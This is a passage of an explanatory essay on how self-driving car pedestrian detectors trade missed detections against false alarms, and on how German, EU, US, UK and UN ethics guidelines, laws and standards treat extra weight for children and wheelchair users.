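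A sensible arrangement would let the public choose between settings described by how many people the system fails to detect and how many needless stops it makes. Engineers would then work out how heavily to weight each kind of mistake to get the preferred balance from their network, and repeat this whenever they retrain it. A regulator would set limits that neither manufacturers nor a majority vote could override, such as a maximum miss rate for each group of pedestrians. Ethicists could challenge the options before the public voted on them.

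Such a process might work across borders. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries and found very similar preferences about sharing risks in traffic. Most participants considered how severe an accident would be, as well as how likely it was. This contrasts with the regional differences in the Moral Machine, perhaps because people disagree less about everyday risks than about choosing a victim.

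It also reveals a gap in the six-class survey. Hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h is far more likely to be fatal than at 10 km/h, but a cost matrix that lists only classes penalises missing a pedestrian equally at both speeds. A car maker that wanted to follow the public's view would need penalties that rise with speed. The car would then report a person at a lower probability on a fast road than in a car park, and its passengers would get more false alarms on fast roads.

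The organisers of the vote also have to decide whom to invite. If one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a representative sample of 520 people would include about five wheelchair users, too few to influence an average or to show reliably what wheelchair users want. The organisers would have to invite more wheelchair users than a representative sample would include, just as developers have to collect more pictures of wheelchair users than they would get by photographing an ordinary street.

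## What do ethics guidelines, laws and safety standards require?

Official guidelines and laws mostly permit car makers to give extra weight to children or wheelchair users, but hardly any require it. Even with public support, a maker would need to check that the extra weight is allowed, because it means treating people differently by age or disability, which discrimination rules often forbid. However, a maker that knows its detector misses children five times as often as adults might have a duty to address the problem.

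### No distinction by age in a crash

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission led by a former constitutional judge, with members from philosophy, law, the Catholic church, consumer groups and the car industry. Its 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*, sets out 20 rules, three of which directly concern detection errors.

Rule 5 requires makers to prevent accidents wherever practically possible and to program cars to drive defensively, with "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". Makers can't follow this literally, because a car poses the least risk when it never moves. But the rule gives designers a reason to favour children and wheelchair users, since it singles out vulnerable people for special care.

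When harm is unavoidable, Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that this simple priority could sometimes cause greater harm, for example if the damaged property were a road tanker that spilled its oil, but adopted it because engineers could implement it and it would work in most cases. For a vision system, the rule supports a much higher penalty for mistaking a person for a litter bin than for the reverse. It doesn't settle how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid missing one person, because hard braking can also injure people, including those in the car behind.

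Rule 9 seems to forbid any special treatment of children. In an unavoidable accident, it strictly prohibits distinctions based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against each other, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several. However, it allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

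The commission based the ban on offsetting victims partly on a 2006 judgment about hijacked aircraft, in which Germany's constitutional court refused to let the state sacrifice innocent people to save others. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, a member of the commission said that general programming is different because a car's programmers do not know who its victims will be, whereas the people on the plane are real and identifiable.

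The report compares programming that minimises injuries with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest as long as nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed. By the same reasoning, such programming can be justified if it reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them, so they recommended further study.

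### How equal is "equal measure"?

A heavier weight on children helps them more than it helps adults. Whether this fails the commission's condition depends on the starting point. In an invented example, human drivers would injure 100 adults and 10 children over some distance, and a maker could replace the drivers with one of three self-driving cars.

| | Adults injured | Children injured | Total | Reduction for adults | Reduction for children |
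|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 10 | 110 | | |
| Car A, equal weights | 20 | 5 | 25 | 80% | 50% |
| Car B, more weight on children | 22 | 2 | 24 | 78% | 80% |
| Car C, still more weight | 27 | 1 | 28 | 73% | 90% |

Compared with human drivers, car B reduces the risk to adults and children almost equally, while car A reduces it much more for adults than for children. Car B also injures the fewest people, so it fits the commission's allowance for general programming that reduces injuries.

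However, car B injures two more adults than car A. These adults could object that the vaccination argument does not apply to them, because an adult knows in advance that extra protection for children will not help them. The objection is fair, but the comparison with human drivers fits the report better. The commission used that baseline in rule 2, which permits automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving.

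Car C is harder to defend by the commission's standards. It injures one fewer child than car B but five more adults, and it injures more people in total than either of the other cars.

### What the EU group allows

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by a European Commission expert group, starts from the inequalities that already exist on the road. It recommends comparing each group's share of the harm with its share of the time that people spend on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of the hours and 15% of the deaths, their share of the deaths would be three times their share of the hours. Counting by the hour matters because people who find the streets dangerous may stay at home, which keeps the number of injuries low without making the streets safer for them.

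Under the group's recommendation 5, policymakers may require carmakers to show how their cars reduce such a disparity, for instance by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more room. The group's other examples include wheelchair users, people with impaired vision and young children, whose movements are hard to predict. Bonnefon and colleagues argue that such measures correct an inequality that results partly from how people drive now. They deny that this gives a cyclist's safety greater value than anyone else's.

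The EU recommendation allows the extra protection only if there is evidence that the car can detect and respond to the group reliably and that the group suffers a high rate of harm for its time on the road. The protection must also not raise the total harm to any other group above its present level. Car C would meet this last condition because it would injure 27 adults, far fewer than the 100 whom human drivers would injure. Under these conditions, the recommendation allows a heavier weight on children than the German reasoning supports.

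The condition about reliable detection could exclude the people who most need help. Six driving datasets together contain about 60 wheelchair users, too few to show that a car detects them reliably. The condition makes sense for driving behaviour, since a car cannot slow down for a wheelchair user it has not recognised. It makes less sense for training, where designers can favour wheelchair users even if the finished car recognises only a "person".

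### Can a training weight select a victim?

The two reports differ in tone, but they mostly cover different moments. The German ban on distinctions by age applies when a car can no longer avoid hitting somebody, whereas a loss weight takes effect months earlier, when it helps the network learn to detect children. A car that detects a child sooner is less likely to get into such an emergency.

Bonnefon and colleagues treat a dilemma as the extreme end of the risk management that a car carries out throughout a journey. They consider what the car does in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car followed their principles during the whole sequence that led to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the crash. They also suspect that it would be unethical and illegal to let a car actively choose a particular person to hit, which is close to the German commission's position.

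A weight set in training still affects what a car does in an emergency, though. Suppose a car cannot stop in time but can steer left or right. A faint shape on the left resembles a child, and one on the right resembles an adult. Each has a 20% chance of being a person. Because the designers gave children a weight of 5, the network scores the shape on the left at 0.56 and the one on the right at 0.2. A planner that steers away from the shape with the higher score will turn right, towards the possible adult. The car has then favoured a child over an adult in an unavoidable accident, although nobody programmed it to do so.

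Dividing the odds by 5 for both shapes would bring the left-hand score back to 0.2 but cut the right-hand score to about 0.05, so the car would still turn right. Designers could instead keep the weighted scores for deciding whether to brake and use a separately calibrated estimate to decide where to steer. Steering to avoid a possible child can direct the car at somebody else, which braking does not usually do.

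### German law in late 2026

Germany made part of rule 9 binding in 2021, when parliament added provisions on driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act. The Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz as *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), requires such vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable and the system must choose between harms, it must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers a human life, it may not apply any further weighting based on personal characteristics. The government's explanation of the bill, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag (the federal parliament), lists age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of these characteristics.

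This ban applies only when danger to life is unavoidable. It does not stop a designer from giving children more weight in training, or from making a car slow down near a wheelchair user. The Act also omits the commission's ban on offsetting victims and its allowance for general programming, so it does not settle whether a car may consider the number of people in danger.

It is less clear whether the Act ever requires the extra weight. A lawyer could argue that a system which often overlooks children is not designed to prevent and reduce harm. But the Act names no group that deserves special attention and sets no maximum miss rate, so a maker could reply that its car prevents a great deal of harm overall. The European Convention on Human Rights also requires states to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers they know about. A regulator that learned that a system detected children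 much less reliably than adults might therefore have to act, but the duty is limited and does not require states to ban road traffic because it is dangerous.

Enforcement depends heavily on the maker, who must formally declare that the vehicle meets the requirements. According to the government's explanation, the authorities could rely on this declaration for a transitional period if they could not yet check a technical requirement themselves. Each vehicle's keeper must also store data about accidents and near misses, including speed, position and weather. The Act's list of required data does not expressly include what the car detected. A regulator could therefore learn from the listed data that a car braked late, but perhaps not that its software had mistaken a child for a litter bin.

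These provisions apply to cars that operate without a driver in approved areas, and so far they affect few vehicles. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), an overview by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reports that neither these cars nor less advanced ones, which may prompt a driver to take over, have reached the market in significant numbers. Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering the less advanced kind because of high costs and weak demand.

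Denner (2026) reported in *Points trading banned* that a further amendment to the Act took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers matters such as the trade in penalty points. The research service describes the bill's change to the rules on automated driving as a simplification of terms for the less advanced vehicles.

The EU's 2022 approval rules for driverless vehicles contain a similar ban on weighting by personal characteristics. They also forbid a vehicle to prioritise protecting the people inside it over protecting those outside. That would rule out an "egoistic" cost matrix, at least if it made the finished car favour its occupants in this way. As of May 2026, makers could use EU approval only for small series of up to 1,500 such vehicles.

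### What the AI Act asks of training data

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of systems it classes as high-risk to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for biases that could endanger people's health and safety or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

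The Act requires data to have statistical properties that suit the people on whom the system will be used. "Representative" data therefore need not match how often each group appears on the street, and a developer could defend including extra pictures of wheelchair users. A developer who applied this rule to a pedestrian detector would find it hard to justify a dataset with only three such pictures.

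But the Act's data requirements do not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's existing approval laws and requires the European Commission to take the data requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. The requirements do apply directly to the developer of a police face-matching system. German lawyers also have to work out how the Act fits with existing rules on who pays after a crash. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages count this among the main challenges for bringing automated cars to market.

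For cars, the closest equivalent to the AI Act's data rules is ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary document that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. Developers who follow it must work out what their data needs to contain for the vehicle to be safe, look for gaps that could make it unsafe, and record the evidence. They would have to think about, for example, whether their pictures include enough children at dusk. But the document does not set a share of children in the data or a maximum miss rate for them. It covers safety rather than fairness, so a difference between groups matters only if it exposes somebody to an unreasonable risk.

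### Limiting misses and false alarms together

A regulator can also test what the car does without considering how the maker trained its system. Such a test has to limit both misses and false alarms.

If a rule allowed the detector that faced ten pedestrians at most two misses and four false alarms, only the middle of its three thresholds, 0.5, would pass. A threshold of 0.8 gives four misses, and 0.2 gives 11 false alarms. If the rule allowed at most one miss and four false alarms, none of the three would pass, and the maker would probably need a better detector. The regulator sets the two limits and the maker may choose any setting that meets both, so the regulator never has to state how many false alarms a miss is worth.

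The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in 2024. It covers automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks, most of which have a human driver. In the pedestrian tests, the car must stop without touching a dummy. The tests take place in daylight and in darkness, at speeds from 10 to 65 km/h, depending on what the dummy is doing. One dummy represents an average adult man and the other a child of about six or seven. The child dummy runs out from behind parked cars while the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h.

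Two further tests check for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h in both, over a steel plate like those that cover holes at road works in one and between two parked cars in the other. It fails if the system adds braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to any braking by the driver.

The limit on false alarms is much looser than the limit on misses. A car that braked for a shadow once every 1,000 kilometres would infuriate its owner, but it would probably pass, because neither test includes such a shadow. Makers who want to sell cars have their own reasons to avoid such false alarms, so the looser limit may not matter much.

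Because the standard includes a child dummy, a system that stops only for adults cannot meet it. This requirement comes closer to a duty to detect children than anything in the German or EU texts. But the standard tests the child dummy only in daylight, although the detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children more often at night. No dummy uses a wheelchair. The standard also does not compare skin tones or clothes, so it could not reveal a bias by skin tone or a failure like the one that Kidd and Spivey found with reflective strips.

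No car has to meet the standard yet. As issued, it gave most makers until September 2029 to comply. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main American trade association, asked a federal appeals court to overturn it. The association had warned that cars built to meet the standard would brake when drivers did not expect it, and that other vehicles would hit them from behind. It objected to the regulator's decision to favour fewer misses over fewer false alarms.

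### Safe on average, or safe for everyone?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more general aim, that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and should make the roads safer overall. The transport secretary must issue a statement of safety principles written to achieve this, after consulting road safety groups, the industry and organisations that represent road users.

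If one injured pedestrian in a hundred used a wheelchair, a car that doubled the risk to wheelchair users but halved it for all other pedestrians would still reduce pedestrian injuries by 48.5%. Wheelchair users have a better argument when the car is compared with a careful and competent driver. Such a driver does not routinely overlook them and slows down outside a primary school, so a car that failed in either respect would fall short, however much it reduced injuries overall. The statement could set a maximum miss rate for each group, but the Act does not require one.

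For automated driving, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules relies on a safety case, in which the maker argues, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An inspector could ask for miss rates by age or disability as part of that evidence. An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, is more specific. It requires cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. A running child is faster than that, and neither approach sets a separate limit for children or wheelchair users.

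### The gateway that no rule reaches

These requirements directly address training data but not loss weights or decision rules, and for cars they do so mainly through a voluntary standard. The American standard tests the decision rule indirectly, because a car with a badly chosen threshold will either hit the dummy or brake unnecessarily for the steel plate.

No rule deals with the weights in the training loss. The German ban on "weighting" applies only to what a car does once lives are in danger. Road tests can catch a network whose weights make it miss the adult or child dummy, but they don't measure how well it detects groups that no dummy represents. One maker could give wheelchair users five times the usual weight and another could give them a fifth of it, perhaps because pictures of them caused too many false alarms. Both cars would pass if they stopped for the two dummies but not for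 the steel plate, and neither maker would have to disclose the weight it chose.
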